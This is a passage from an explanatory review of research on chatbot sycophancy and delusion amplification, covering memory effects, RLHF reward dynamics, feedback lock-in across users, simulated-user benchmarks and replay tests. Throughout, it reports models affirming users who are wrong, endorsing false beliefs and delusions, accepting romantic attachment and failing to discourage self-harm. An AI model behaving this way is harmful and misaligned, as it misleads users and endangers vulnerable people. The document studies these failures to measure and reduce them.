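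Several groups have measured whether stored information about a user makes real models more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for their ordinary queries for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. This tests what Myra Cheng (2025) calls social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions and self-image, not just their explicit claims.

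| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's transcript | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile based on the transcript had a much larger effect than the transcript itself. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction caused much of the effect. Some of the transcripts' effect also came from something other than information about the user, since unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length made Gemini 9 points more sycophantic, compared with 12 points for the students' real conversations.

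In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated the two influences more cleanly. They sent 3,298 test messages to 14 models and counted how often the models failed to challenge claims they should have challenged. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user just before the message raised that rate by 7 percentage points on average, while somebody else's profile made little difference. A long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.5 points, but long conversations containing personal material raised it by about 2 points, even when they came from a different persona. The effect of a matching profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The researchers describe the experiment as a stress test with synthetic personas, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens to real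 users.

Commercial memory products produced much larger effects. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, fed them to three such products (Mem0, MemOS and Zep), and then asked a related question in a new chat. Their measure was the share of questions that a model answered correctly without any history but got wrong, in the user's direction, once it had the history or the memories. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

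| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat history | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Zep memories | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| MemOS memories | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Mem0 memories | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Bensal and colleagues trace most of the increase to the step that condenses a chat into notes. The notes record what the user believes and tend to leave out the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the rate was nearly the same whether the assistant in the original chat had supported the user's moral view (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%). When the user admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. The same process also passes on accurate beliefs. When the user had been right, memories corrected 72% to 87% of the models' wrong answers on the moral questions.

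The moral results may overstate the problem, because the stored note describes a norm the user lives by, and a model might reasonably treat it as the standard the user wants applied. The effect on scientific questions is smaller but harder to dismiss, and it is closer to the case of a user with a false theory.

Two other benchmarks cover more ways memory could do this. *PersistBench* (2026) includes tests in which a stored note describes the user as an expert, and the model defers to a clearly wrong opinion. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines agents that can, on their own initiative, save a user's claim in a lasting profile or a reusable skill.

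Together, these studies make a good case that memory can make deployed models more sycophantic. But Jain and colleagues built their own memory profiles, and Bensal and colleagues invented the users. In each experiment, the researchers also fixed the history before the model gave the reply they scored. They measured how the chatbot responded to the user, but not whether a more agreeable reply would have made the user more certain.

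### How training on ratings can strengthen agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on a reward model, a program that learns to score any reply by training on people's choices between pairs of replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which training a chatbot for high scores makes it agree more often with false claims.

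They treat training as multiplying the probability of every possible reply by e^(β × reward) and then rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the training pushes. The proof says that agreement rises exactly when it goes along with a higher value of e^(β × reward) among the untrained model's replies, which for a single false claim comes to:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average e^(β × reward) of agreeing replies) / (average e^(β × reward) of correcting replies)

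If all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies get another, training raises the log-odds of agreeing by β times the gap between the scores. When β is large, a slight preference among raters can greatly change how often the chatbot agrees. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that raters prefer the more flattering reply 55 times in 100. In the standard reward model, the gap is then the log-odds of that preference, ln(55/45), or about 0.2. A chatbot that agreed with a false claim 20% of the time before training will agree 41% of the time if β is 5, and 65% if β is 10. If the raters instead prefer correction 55 times in 100, the same training lowers agreement to 8% and 3%, respectively.

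Raters can prefer agreeing replies in most comparisons even when light training on those comparisons would reduce sycophancy. Suppose agreeing replies win 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally good. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds slightly favour correction, so light training would reduce sycophancy.

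Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the highest-scoring of several replies was chosen, adding more candidates made the chosen reply more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Although the reward models favoured correction on most questions, a model fully trained with RLHF was still more sycophantic overall than its predecessor.

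People's preference for agreement also seems weaker than one might expect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared chosen and rejected replies in three large collections of ratings. In each, the most common result was that the two replies were equally agreeable. Raters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena's and 1.5 in Community Alignment's. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. For false moral or interpersonal claims, however, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

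This bears directly on Gallacher's assumption that agreement satisfies users, because Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings lead to more sycophancy than ratings by outsiders, since people who hold the misconception in their question will prefer answers that confirm it. The difference between the collections fits the conjecture but doesn't establish it, because they also differ in their raters, questions and instructions.

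Shapira and colleagues' analysis seems to support replacing human raters with an AI judge, but this may bring sycophancy back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" included avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on such criteria for 1,000 steps agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for criteria that favoured the opposite values and 37.9% for neutral ones. The gap grew throughout training. But the researchers had deliberately picked 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy. When they tested 20 random values, some increased it and others reduced it.

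### One chatbot, many users

Retraining also connects users, because what one person teaches the chatbot reaches everyone else. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* presents a Bayesian model in which N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, each of them takes a new noisy measurement, the AI pools the people's beliefs, and the people update on its answer. They treat that answer as independent of their own views, although it already includes them. As a result, they count their own evidence twice, and the AI picks up their inflated confidence in the next round.

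Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. One extra unit of confidence from the AI adds λ₂ to every person and comes back to the AI as:

loop gain = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Everyone eventually finds the truth if the gain is 1 or less, but nobody does if it is higher. Above 1, the echo compounds while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so chance errors in the first few rounds become permanent. In 15 simulated runs with a gain of 1.1, the group became certain of a false value every time.

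With one user, the condition requires at least one party to trust the other more than itself. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough, so feedback too weak to lock in one user's beliefs could still lock in the whole group's. If λ₁ stays the same as the number of users grows, lock-in looks almost unavoidable for a chatbot with a billion users. If the AI instead divides a fixed total weight among its users, their number no longer affects the condition.

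The researchers also ran a version with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions on four contentious topics from Reddit and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that could see all their opinions. On every topic, the group converged near one extreme. This resembles the mathematical model, but the simulation involved no retraining, and the prompts set how much each agent trusted the authority. The convergence may also come partly from GPT-4.1-Nano's own leanings, since Probine and colleagues found that a shared pull moved simulated groups more than their members' influence on one another did.

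The researchers also looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT models over a year. If the loop exists, the range of ideas in users' messages should begin to shrink faster when a newly trained version arrives. On the main measure, which covered moral, political and religious concepts, this happened at all three version changes. Over the longer term, diversity fell among GPT-4's users but rose among GPT-3.5's. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, they found signs of a loss of diversity after version changes on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. A new version might also change what people use a chatbot for, and a narrower range of topics doesn't mean anyone has become surer of a falsehood. The researchers call the evidence early-stage.

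### Training against sycophancy

Developers can also push in the other direction by correcting the model harder as it becomes more sycophantic, which makes the feedback negative, as in a thermostat. Suppose that, in the satisfaction rule above, the company's corrections remove a fixed share of π each round. For a user convinced of a falsehood, whom an impartial chatbot would agree with 40% of the time, π then levels off. To keep π below one-sixth, the company must remove at least 4% of it each round, twice the 2% rate at which satisfaction moves it.

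Shapira and colleagues propose doing this during training, by subtracting a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false claim. In the 55-in-100 example, a penalty of 0.2 cancels the raters' bias toward agreement and keeps agreement at its original 20%, and a larger penalty would lower it further. They prove that the smallest penalty that prevents an increase also changes the trained chatbot least. They didn't test the penalty themselves, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a chatbot in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Someone must also know which claims are false, which is easy for a trivia question but much harder for a user's new theory.

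A correction that holds with one kind of stored information about the user may not hold with another. GPT-5.1 did not become significantly more sycophantic when given Jain and colleagues' user profiles, but its successor, GPT-5.2, gave sycophantic answers to 41% of the moral questions when given Mem0's notes. Bensal and colleagues reduced the effect without retraining any model, by having the memory system store either the assistant's messages as well as the user's or a summary of the whole conversation.

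The clearest example of both forces in a deployed chatbot is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. It did so because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that its training had put too much weight on short-term signals of what people liked. Gallacher assumes the same mechanism, but here it worked through a new version for all users at once. None of the studies here shows a deployed chatbot growing more sycophantic towards one person because that person was pleased. The problem continued after the rollback. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi the following month.

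## What happens when one language model plays the user and another the chatbot?

In a closed-loop simulation, a second language model plays the user and answers each of the chatbot's replies as it arrives. This can show how the replies change the user, at least a simulated one, which the memory experiments could not do. Researchers can run such a conversation hundreds of times without involving a vulnerable person. The main difficulty is separating the chatbot's effect on the simulated user from the effect of the researchers' instructions.

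### The parts of a simulation

Researchers start with a persona, the character that the simulated user plays, such as a recently widowed retiree. Their instructions can make this character gullible, stubborn or increasingly demanding, or leave its reactions to the language model. The researchers also choose the chatbot to test, which may have its own instructions, and the number of turns. A judge then scores each message, for instance for how paranoid it is. The judge is usually another language model working from written criteria, because few research teams could read tens of thousands of messages.

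The studies differ most in how they tell the simulated user to react to the chatbot. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) only asks the simulated user to imitate a real person's posts. *Spiral-Bench* (Sam Paech, 2025) has it play a highly suggestible "seeker". *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) builds the delusion's growth into the scenario. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) orders the simulated user to keep escalating even when the chatbot resists.

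| Study | Simulated user | How the user should react | Length | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dohnány and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini as a worried employee | According to a set level of paranoia | 10 turns | GPT-4o-mini |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | GPT-5-nano imitating Reddit users | In that person's style | 34 turns | A trained classifier |
| Paech | Kimi-K2 as a seeker | Trustingly | 20 turns | A language model |
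| *The Psychogenic Machine* | Structured scenarios | Along a set progression | 12 turns | A language model |
| Singh and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 as four different people | By escalating regardless | Up to 12 turns | Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 |

### Paranoia about a missed lunch

Dohnány and colleagues used a simulation to test whether paranoia passes in both directions between user and chatbot. GPT-4o-mini filled every role. One copy played an employee who wondered, after their team went to lunch without them, whether the team was trying to exclude them. A second copy played the chatbot, using one of six personas that ranged from reinforcing the paranoia to only asking questions. A third rated each message for paranoia on a scale from 1 to 10. They ran every pairing of user and chatbot ten times, for 300 conversations in total.

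They then fitted two regressions, which are equations that predict one quantity from several others. In simplified form, these are:

user's paranoia = s × user's own previous paranoia + 0.374 × chatbot's previous paranoia + adjustments

chatbot's paranoia = 0.450 × user's previous paranoia + k × chatbot's own previous paranoia + adjustments

The adjustments account for each pairing's average paranoia and for how far the conversation has gone. If the coefficients are in rating points, the second equation predicts that when two user messages differ by one point of paranoia and all else is equal, the chatbot's replies will differ by 0.45 points. Both effects are statistically significant (p < 0.001).

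These equations have the same form as the linear loop for two parties, with c = 0.374 and m = 0.450. The product of c and m is only 0.17, but the loop gain also depends on s and k, the fractions of their own paranoia that the two parties carry over from one message to their next. The gain is 0.17 / [(1 − s)(1 − k)], which exceeds 1 if both fractions are above about 0.59. The values of c and m are evidence that each party influences the other, but the paper doesn't report s or k, so we can't tell whether the loop would run away.

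Dohnány and colleagues chose the chatbot's personas to represent habits that a chatbot might pick up over a long relationship with a user. Because the researchers assigned the personas, they could test whether changing the chatbot's behavior made the simulated user more paranoid. But comparing the personas can't show how often GPT-4o-mini would start reinforcing paranoia without being told to. Conversations with an uninstructed chatbot would be the natural baseline for that.

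The personas also make the regressions harder to interpret. Both parties may become steadily more paranoid when the chatbot reinforces paranoia, and less so when it is calmer. The adjustments remove each pairing's average level and the trend that all conversations share, but not a trend specific to one pairing. Two parties whose paranoia rises for separate reasons could therefore appear to influence each other. Using one model for both roles adds to the problem, because two copies of GPT-4o-mini might drift towards a shared opinion, as the agents in Probine and colleagues' study did.

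### Users copied from Reddit

Shimgekar and colleagues based their simulated users on real Reddit users. They selected 1,598 people who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about paranoia, hearing voices, feeling unreal and similar experiences. A comparison group came from forums about cooking, physics, engineering and home repairs. The researchers gave GPT-5-nano five of a person's posts and asked it to reply in that person's style, in one to three sentences. They didn't instruct it to become more paranoid or deluded. GPT-5-nano then talked with GPT-5 or a small version of Llama or Qwen for 34 turns, which in the paper's printed examples means 17 messages from each side.

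The simulated users imitated real people's vocabulary fairly well. On a standard measure of word use, their messages correlated at 0.75 to 0.80 with the posts of the person each was imitating, compared with 0.61 to 0.70 for a random person from the same group.

A classifier gave each of the simulated user's messages a "DelusionScore" from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in this score per turn. The first three columns of results come from an analysis that matched the two groups on posting habits and language, and the last comes from one that did not.

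| Chatbot | Paranoia and related forums | Comparison forums | Paranoia and related forums, chatbot told the score | Paranoia and related forums, no matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.024 | −0.016 | −0.019 | −0.001 |
| Llama | +0.020 | −0.018 | −0.019 | +0.014 |
| Qwen | +0.020 | −0.014 | −0.017 | +0.004 |

The paper's headline figure is an average increase of 233% over the comparison group. The paper gives no formula, but the number matches the average slopes in its table. These are +0.0213 for the first group and −0.016 for the comparison group, and the difference, 0.0373, is 233% of 0.016. The figure compares two slopes, so it doesn't mean that delusional language more than tripled. It also depends heavily on a small denominator. If the comparison group's score had fallen by 0.001 per turn instead of 0.016, the same rise in the first group would have produced a figure of more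 than 2,200%. The average scores, 0.74 for the first group and 0.37 for the comparison group, are easier to interpret.

The rise also depends on how the data are analyzed. Without matching, it disappears for GPT-5 and nearly disappears for Qwen. Matching removed only one of the 1,598 people, so the difference presumably comes from how the analysis weights different groups of users.

#### Does the score track belief or topic?

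Shimgekar and colleagues trained the classifier to distinguish posts in the first set of forums from posts in the second. It therefore learned how people write in those forums, which may not reflect how strongly they believe something. One of the forums was about maladaptive daydreaming, where people discuss absorbing fantasies. In the paper's main example, which it paraphrases, a user imagines running a small café. The score rises from 0.42 to 0.90 as the café starts to feel "remembered". But by the seventh message the user also asks for a story from the point of view of one of the café's regulars, so part of the conversation is fiction writing.

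The comparison user's first message, a remark about someone's large paycheck, scores 0.45, slightly higher than the first message about the café. When annotators labelled 100 posts as delusional or not, the classifier matched their labels on 76.

The results for individual themes also suggest that topic affects the score. Scores rose in conversations about global warming and astrology, as well as surveillance. With GPT-5, the score rose by 0.024 per turn overall, but by no more than 0.013 per turn within any theme. Unless the researchers calculated these rates differently, part of the overall rise must come from conversations moving towards higher-scoring topics. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that the score may partly reflect topic, and describe the conversations as stress tests.

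#### Telling the chatbot the score

The two opposite trends could arise without any influence from the chatbot. GPT-5-nano receives the same five posts on every turn, so if the opening message is unusual for that person, later messages may drift back to the person's usual level. Scores would rise after an unusually mild opening message from someone on a paranoia forum, and fall after an unusually high-scoring one from someone on a cooking forum.

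The best evidence against this explanation is the paper's intervention. Before each reply, the researchers told the chatbot the "delusion score" of the user's latest message and asked it to respond accordingly. With all three chatbots, the score then fell over the course of the conversation. Only the chatbot's instructions had changed, so its replies must have affected what the simulated users wrote. In the example without the intervention, GPT-5 had called the café vision beautiful, but with it the chatbot pointed out that repetition can make an idea feel more certain than it is.

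This finding doesn't explain why the intervention worked. The words "delusion score" might make a chatbot more cautious whatever number follows them. The researchers could test this by giving the chatbot a random score, or the same score on every turn. A cautious chatbot could also lower the score by changing the subject, without making the user any less convinced.

### Ranking chatbots under pressure

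Benchmarks use simulated users to compare chatbots. Spiral-Bench runs 30 conversations between each chatbot and a simulated user, the seeker, who may chase conspiracy theories or brainstorm wild ideas, depending on the scenario. A judge model then labels the chatbot's protective and risky behaviours. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports that at the launch in August 2025, GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 points and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these scores are only of historical interest.

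*The Psychogenic Machine* tests eight models on each of 16 scenarios, for a total of 1,536 turns. The scenarios cover delusions of being loved by someone, of having a grand or messianic role, and of finding personal messages in ordinary events. A judge scored whether each reply confirmed the delusion, enabled harm or tried to intervene for the user's safety. All eight models strongly tended to perpetuate delusions instead of challenging them.

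More recent results come from two benchmarks with a broader scope. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) ran 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations with ten leading models. The models avoided the harmful behaviour under test in 53.1% of evaluations and showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7%. But the 809 behaviours range from privacy to learning, so the averages provide little information about delusions in particular.

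In a benchmark that appeared in November 2026, Singh and colleagues study attachment to a chatbot, where a similar loop may operate. In real cases, they write, a user expresses a little affection or dependence, the chatbot accepts it, and the user goes slightly further next time. Their simulated users are a student, an aspiring writer, a lawyer and a widower, who each open with an ordinary request. In four of the five conditions, the user then increasingly treats the chatbot as a person, an object of affection, a substitute for other people, or all three. In the control condition, the same user does none of this.

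The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models, and a judge scored every reply from 0 (maintains a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the behaviour) on each of seven signals. The table shows each model's average score over all five conditions and how quickly it came to accept being treated as a person when the user escalated in all three ways.

| Chatbot | Average score | Change per turn in accepting personhood |
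|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | +0.01 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | +0.34 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | +0.29 |
| Older Grok Fast | 0.99 | +0.22 |

Models from the same company scored much more alike than models of similar size from different companies. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that training after the initial language-learning stage matters more than size. Under the combined pressure, six of the eight models, all but the two Claude models, reinforced the user's behaviour significantly more than in the control condition.

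The models tested were free to consumers in April 2026 and are no longer the newest. The conversations were also short, at 12 turns each. In a 36-turn pilot run, the older Grok model ended up calling the user "my beloved". Singh and colleagues conclude that 12 turns probably understate how far models will go, though one pilot run is weak evidence for this.

### Who is doing the escalating?

If a simulated user is instructed to escalate, the simulation cannot show that the chatbot caused the escalation. Singh and colleagues instruct the language model playing the user that its character deeply needs the relationship and never has a moment of insight, even if the chatbot interprets the character's behaviour accurately. Before sending a message, the model must check whether an observer would think the character had backed off, and rewrite the message if so. With these instructions, the user's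 attachment would grow even if the chatbot replied only with warnings.

The benchmark therefore measures how the chatbot responds to pressure from the user. In the account of real cases that motivates the benchmark, the chatbot's acceptance encourages the user to go further, but here the simulated user's instructions set that escalation in advance.

Other designs have the same limitation. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each conversation into five equal phases. The simulated user starts with a tentative account of a moral problem, becomes judgmental, then angry, then challenges the chatbot directly, and finally refuses to budge. The schedule depends only on how much of the conversation has passed. Deng and colleagues find that chatbots fail more often as the emotion escalates, but later messages are always more intense, so the failures might be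 due to the length of the conversation, the intensity of the messages, or both. The researchers introduced the schedule because, without it, some simulated users turned hostile at once and others stayed flat throughout. They aim to test chatbots under controlled conditions and don't claim to reproduce real users.

The chatbot can make more of a difference when the simulated user is suggestible, like Spiral-Bench's seeker, but the researcher still decides how suggestible the seeker is. In the linear loop, suggestibility is the coefficient c, the effect of the chatbot's agreement on the user. Writing "easily influenced" in a prompt in effect sets c, but its value is unknown until someone measures it.

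The choice of persona can also change which chatbots look safe. For *AI Induced Psychosis*, Tim Hua (2025) had a version of Grok play nine users with psychotic delusions. Claude 4 Sonnet did well in this test but poorly on Spiral-Bench, and Hua concludes that it was particularly susceptible to the seeker. Singh and colleagues, in contrast, found only small differences between their four personas. But those personas shared instructions for escalating and differed mainly in age, job, family situation and style, so the finding may not apply to personas that react differently.

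#### The case for equal pressure

Benchmarks can be useful without showing that chatbots cause delusions. If one chatbot accepts the role of a devoted companion and another declines it when facing the same persona, the difference is informative even if the persona is exaggerated and no one knows how often real users behave that way. A company can also use such a test to check whether a new version of its chatbot is worse than the last.

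In a closed loop, only the instructions and the opening message are the same for every chatbot, because the simulated user's later messages depend on the chatbot's replies. Suppose the script alone gives the user 1 unit of intensity, and the user adds whatever intensity the chatbot showed in its last reply. A chatbot that returns 0.6 of the user's intensity settles at 1.5 units, and one that returns 0.8 settles at 4. The second chatbot is a third more responsive, but its score is more than two and a half times as high.

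This enlargement is misleading unless real users react to chatbots in the same way. The order of the two chatbots is correct either way, so rankings are more trustworthy than the distances between scores.

Conversations can also differ in length. Singh and colleagues allowed the simulated user to give up after repeated refusals, so most conversations with Claude Haiku ended before the most extreme messages were sent. To check whether this distorted the comparison, the researchers filled in the missing turns in two ways. Both widened the gaps between chatbots, so the published averages, if anything, understate the gaps.

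### Can a language model judge the conversation?

A judge model from the same family as the chatbot may miss the same problems the chatbot misses, or favor the chatbot's style. In Dohnány and colleagues' simulation, GPT-4o-mini rated messages that other copies of GPT-4o-mini had written. In *CoMPASS*, Claude Sonnet 4 was both the simulated user and the main judge, and the two Claude chatbots got the best scores.

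Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a second judge, and it ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical). Favouritism by the first judge therefore can't explain the ranking. The choice of model to play the user might still explain part of it, because the researchers didn't repeat the conversations with a different model in that role. For example, a Claude chatbot may more easily predict where a user written by Claude is heading.

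The two judges differed much more on the size of the effects. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the lowest score, 0, to 52% of replies, whereas GPT-5.2 gave it to only 9% and usually gave a 1 instead. Without pressure from the user, the average score was 0.29 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.21 from GPT-5.2. Because GPT-5.2 rarely gave a 0, its scores had less room to rise under pressure.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
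|---|---|---|
| Highest average score relative to lowest | 7.1 times | 2.4 times |
| Chatbots significantly worse under combined pressure | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Significant effects of a single kind of pressure | 22 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

For 7 of the 24 effects of a single kind of pressure, the judges disagreed about whether the pressure had made the chatbot better or worse. A rank correlation can hide such disagreement because it measures only whether the judges put the conversations in the same order. The correlation was 0.80 across all 800 conversations, but it averaged 0.47 within the conversations of a single chatbot. The overall correlation was high mostly because both judges distinguished Claude from Grok.

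To demonstrate amplification, a study has to show that a score rises during a conversation, or rises more than in a control condition. The two judges differed most on these two measures. Singh and colleagues treat only the ranking of the chatbots as robust, and note that neither judge is a person who could settle their disagreement.

Human checks in other studies are moderately encouraging. In Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' benchmark, the judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The researchers report a Cohen's kappa of 0.667, which means the judge achieved two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance agreement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* had two people as well as GPT-5 grade every turn. But a judge that usually agrees with experts about whether a reply was harmful may be less accurate about whether one paranoid message is slightly more paranoid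 than the last.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones. They collected 1,000 real conversations in which someone worked with a chatbot on a single task, such as a job application, a travel plan or a question about mental health. They summarized each task in a sentence and had seven kinds of simulated user attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini. Six were ordinary language models with a prompt, and the seventh, UserLM, was a model trained on real users' messages.

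The prompted models were easier to talk to than real people. They gave much more positive feedback, often expressed joy, and volunteered more about their relationships, their past and their plans. They wrote between 309 and 2,102 words per conversation, while real users wrote an average of 150. Most of the models also made far fewer grammatical errors.

Detailed personas did not fix this. When the researchers replaced "a human user" with a character suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes, all three prompted models wrote more and disclosed a less realistic amount of personal information. UserLM was closer to real users on most measures, though it wrote only 90 words per conversation. It had an advantage in this comparison because some of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data.

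Liu and colleagues worry that such easy users make chatbots look more capable than they are. In studies of belief amplification, these simulated users could make the danger look either greater or smaller than it is. One who welcomes and elaborates on every reply would exaggerate the danger by keeping a spiral going when a real person might have lost interest, changed the subject or closed the window. But one who explains their situation in long, clear messages gives the chatbot more evidence that something is wrong. A chatbot that would detect a fully described delusion might miss it in a real user's brief, vague remarks.

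Real users can differ from the seeker persona. Allan Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT for a reality check, and each time its answer could have ended the spiral. A simulated user who trusts readily may never ask, and one required to escalate would ignore an honest answer, so the simulation would miss one of the points at which a chatbot's honesty matters most.

The Liu study covers practical tasks, so it doesn't show how realistically a language model imitates someone with a growing delusion. Shimgekar and colleagues' comparison of word use is closer to the subject, but it only tests style. A simulated user could match a person's vocabulary and still change its stated beliefs much more readily. Researchers could test this by showing people and simulated users the same reply about a harmless belief and comparing how far each group's confidence moves. If the simulated users' confidence moved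 twice as far, a simulation would double c, and a loop with a real gain of 0.6 would appear to have a gain of 1.2.

### Controls that would show amplification

A simulation shows that a chatbot and a user amplify each other only if belief rises more when each responds to the other than when one of them doesn't. Several controls would help test this, and most are easy to run with simulated users.

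| Change to the simulation | What a comparison with the full loop would show |
|---|---|
| The chatbot sends only brief, neutral acknowledgements | How far the user's belief rises without the chatbot's help |
| The user receives replies that the chatbot wrote to someone else | Whether it matters that the replies respond to this user |
| The chatbot sees only the user's opening message | Whether the user's growing confidence affects the replies |
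| The user has no instruction to escalate | How much of the rise comes from the instruction |
| Models from different families play the two parts | Whether the two parties merely share a leaning |

Suppose a user's paranoia rises by 3 points in the full simulation, by 1.8 points with neutral acknowledgements, and by 2.3 points with replies meant for someone else. Then 1.8 points of the rise would have happened anyway, another 0.5 come from reading the chatbot's usual kind of reply, and the remaining 0.7 depend on the replies being responses to this user. Chandra and colleagues used a similar control, a chatbot that invented evidence at random.

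Existing studies include parts of this design. Dohnány and colleagues varied the chatbot's persona, and Shimgekar and colleagues varied its instructions while keeping the same simulated users. Singh and colleagues included users who don't escalate, but those users were also instructed not to become attached, so a chatbot could hardly have made them attached. A more informative study would give simulated users no instructions about attachment and test whether they become attached to some chatbots but not others.

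## Do longer conversations make a chatbot more likely to go along with a delusion?

Researchers can measure how a conversation affects a chatbot without simulating a user, by replaying a recorded conversation. In a replay test, they give the chatbot the transcript up to and including one of the user's messages and score its reply. They then discard that reply and move on to the user's next message, leaving the original chatbot's answers in the transcript.

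In terms of the linear loop, replay captures m, the effect of the user's confidence on the chatbot, and k, the share of its agreement that the chatbot carries over from earlier replies. It removes c, the chatbot's effect on the user, because the user's messages are fixed in the recording. If a chatbot goes along with a delusion more often late in a replayed conversation, the cause must be in the transcript, since the chatbot could not persuade the user.

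### Adding earlier messages to real conversations

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed the conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The logs come from the same group's corpus, described in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). The main test uses 589 short histories of up to 20 messages each, totalling 12,591 messages. The tested model writes one reply to each user message, and GPT-5.1 judges whether the reply shows a particular behaviour. The 16 behaviours include endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, expressing romantic interest and discouraging self-harm. In earlier validation work, the judging method matched human labels 77.9% of the time.

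For GPT-5.4, the researchers also restored up to 400 of the messages that had preceded each history. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

That figure is based on self-harm histories from only six participants. The researchers could add 350 messages only where the conversation had already run that long, so part of the rise may come from which conversations were included at that length rather than from the added messages. Using the same histories at every length would rule this out. Moore and colleagues show this comparison for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm.

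A longer history also contains more bad replies by the original chatbot, which the tested model may simply imitate. To allow for this, the researchers fitted an equation of this form to each category of behaviour:

chance of the behaviour = baseline + d × (extra messages ÷ 100) + p × (share of the chatbot's earlier replies that show the behaviour)

The coefficient d is the effect of conversation length after controlling for those earlier replies. Every 100 extra messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour, such as declarations of love, by about 6. They lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. Sycophancy and help with harmful acts showed no clear change.

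These are straight lines fitted over a few hundred messages. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of its replies without the extra messages, so a rise of 4 percentage points per 100 messages would bring it to 100% after about 2,100. The increase presumably slows at some point, but nobody has measured it over the thousands of messages that delusional conversations can run to.

### Length or content?

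The equation accounts for the chatbot's earlier replies but not for the user's earlier messages. Another 350 messages from someone with a delusion also add more delusional content, so d measures the effect of more delusional conversation, not of length alone.

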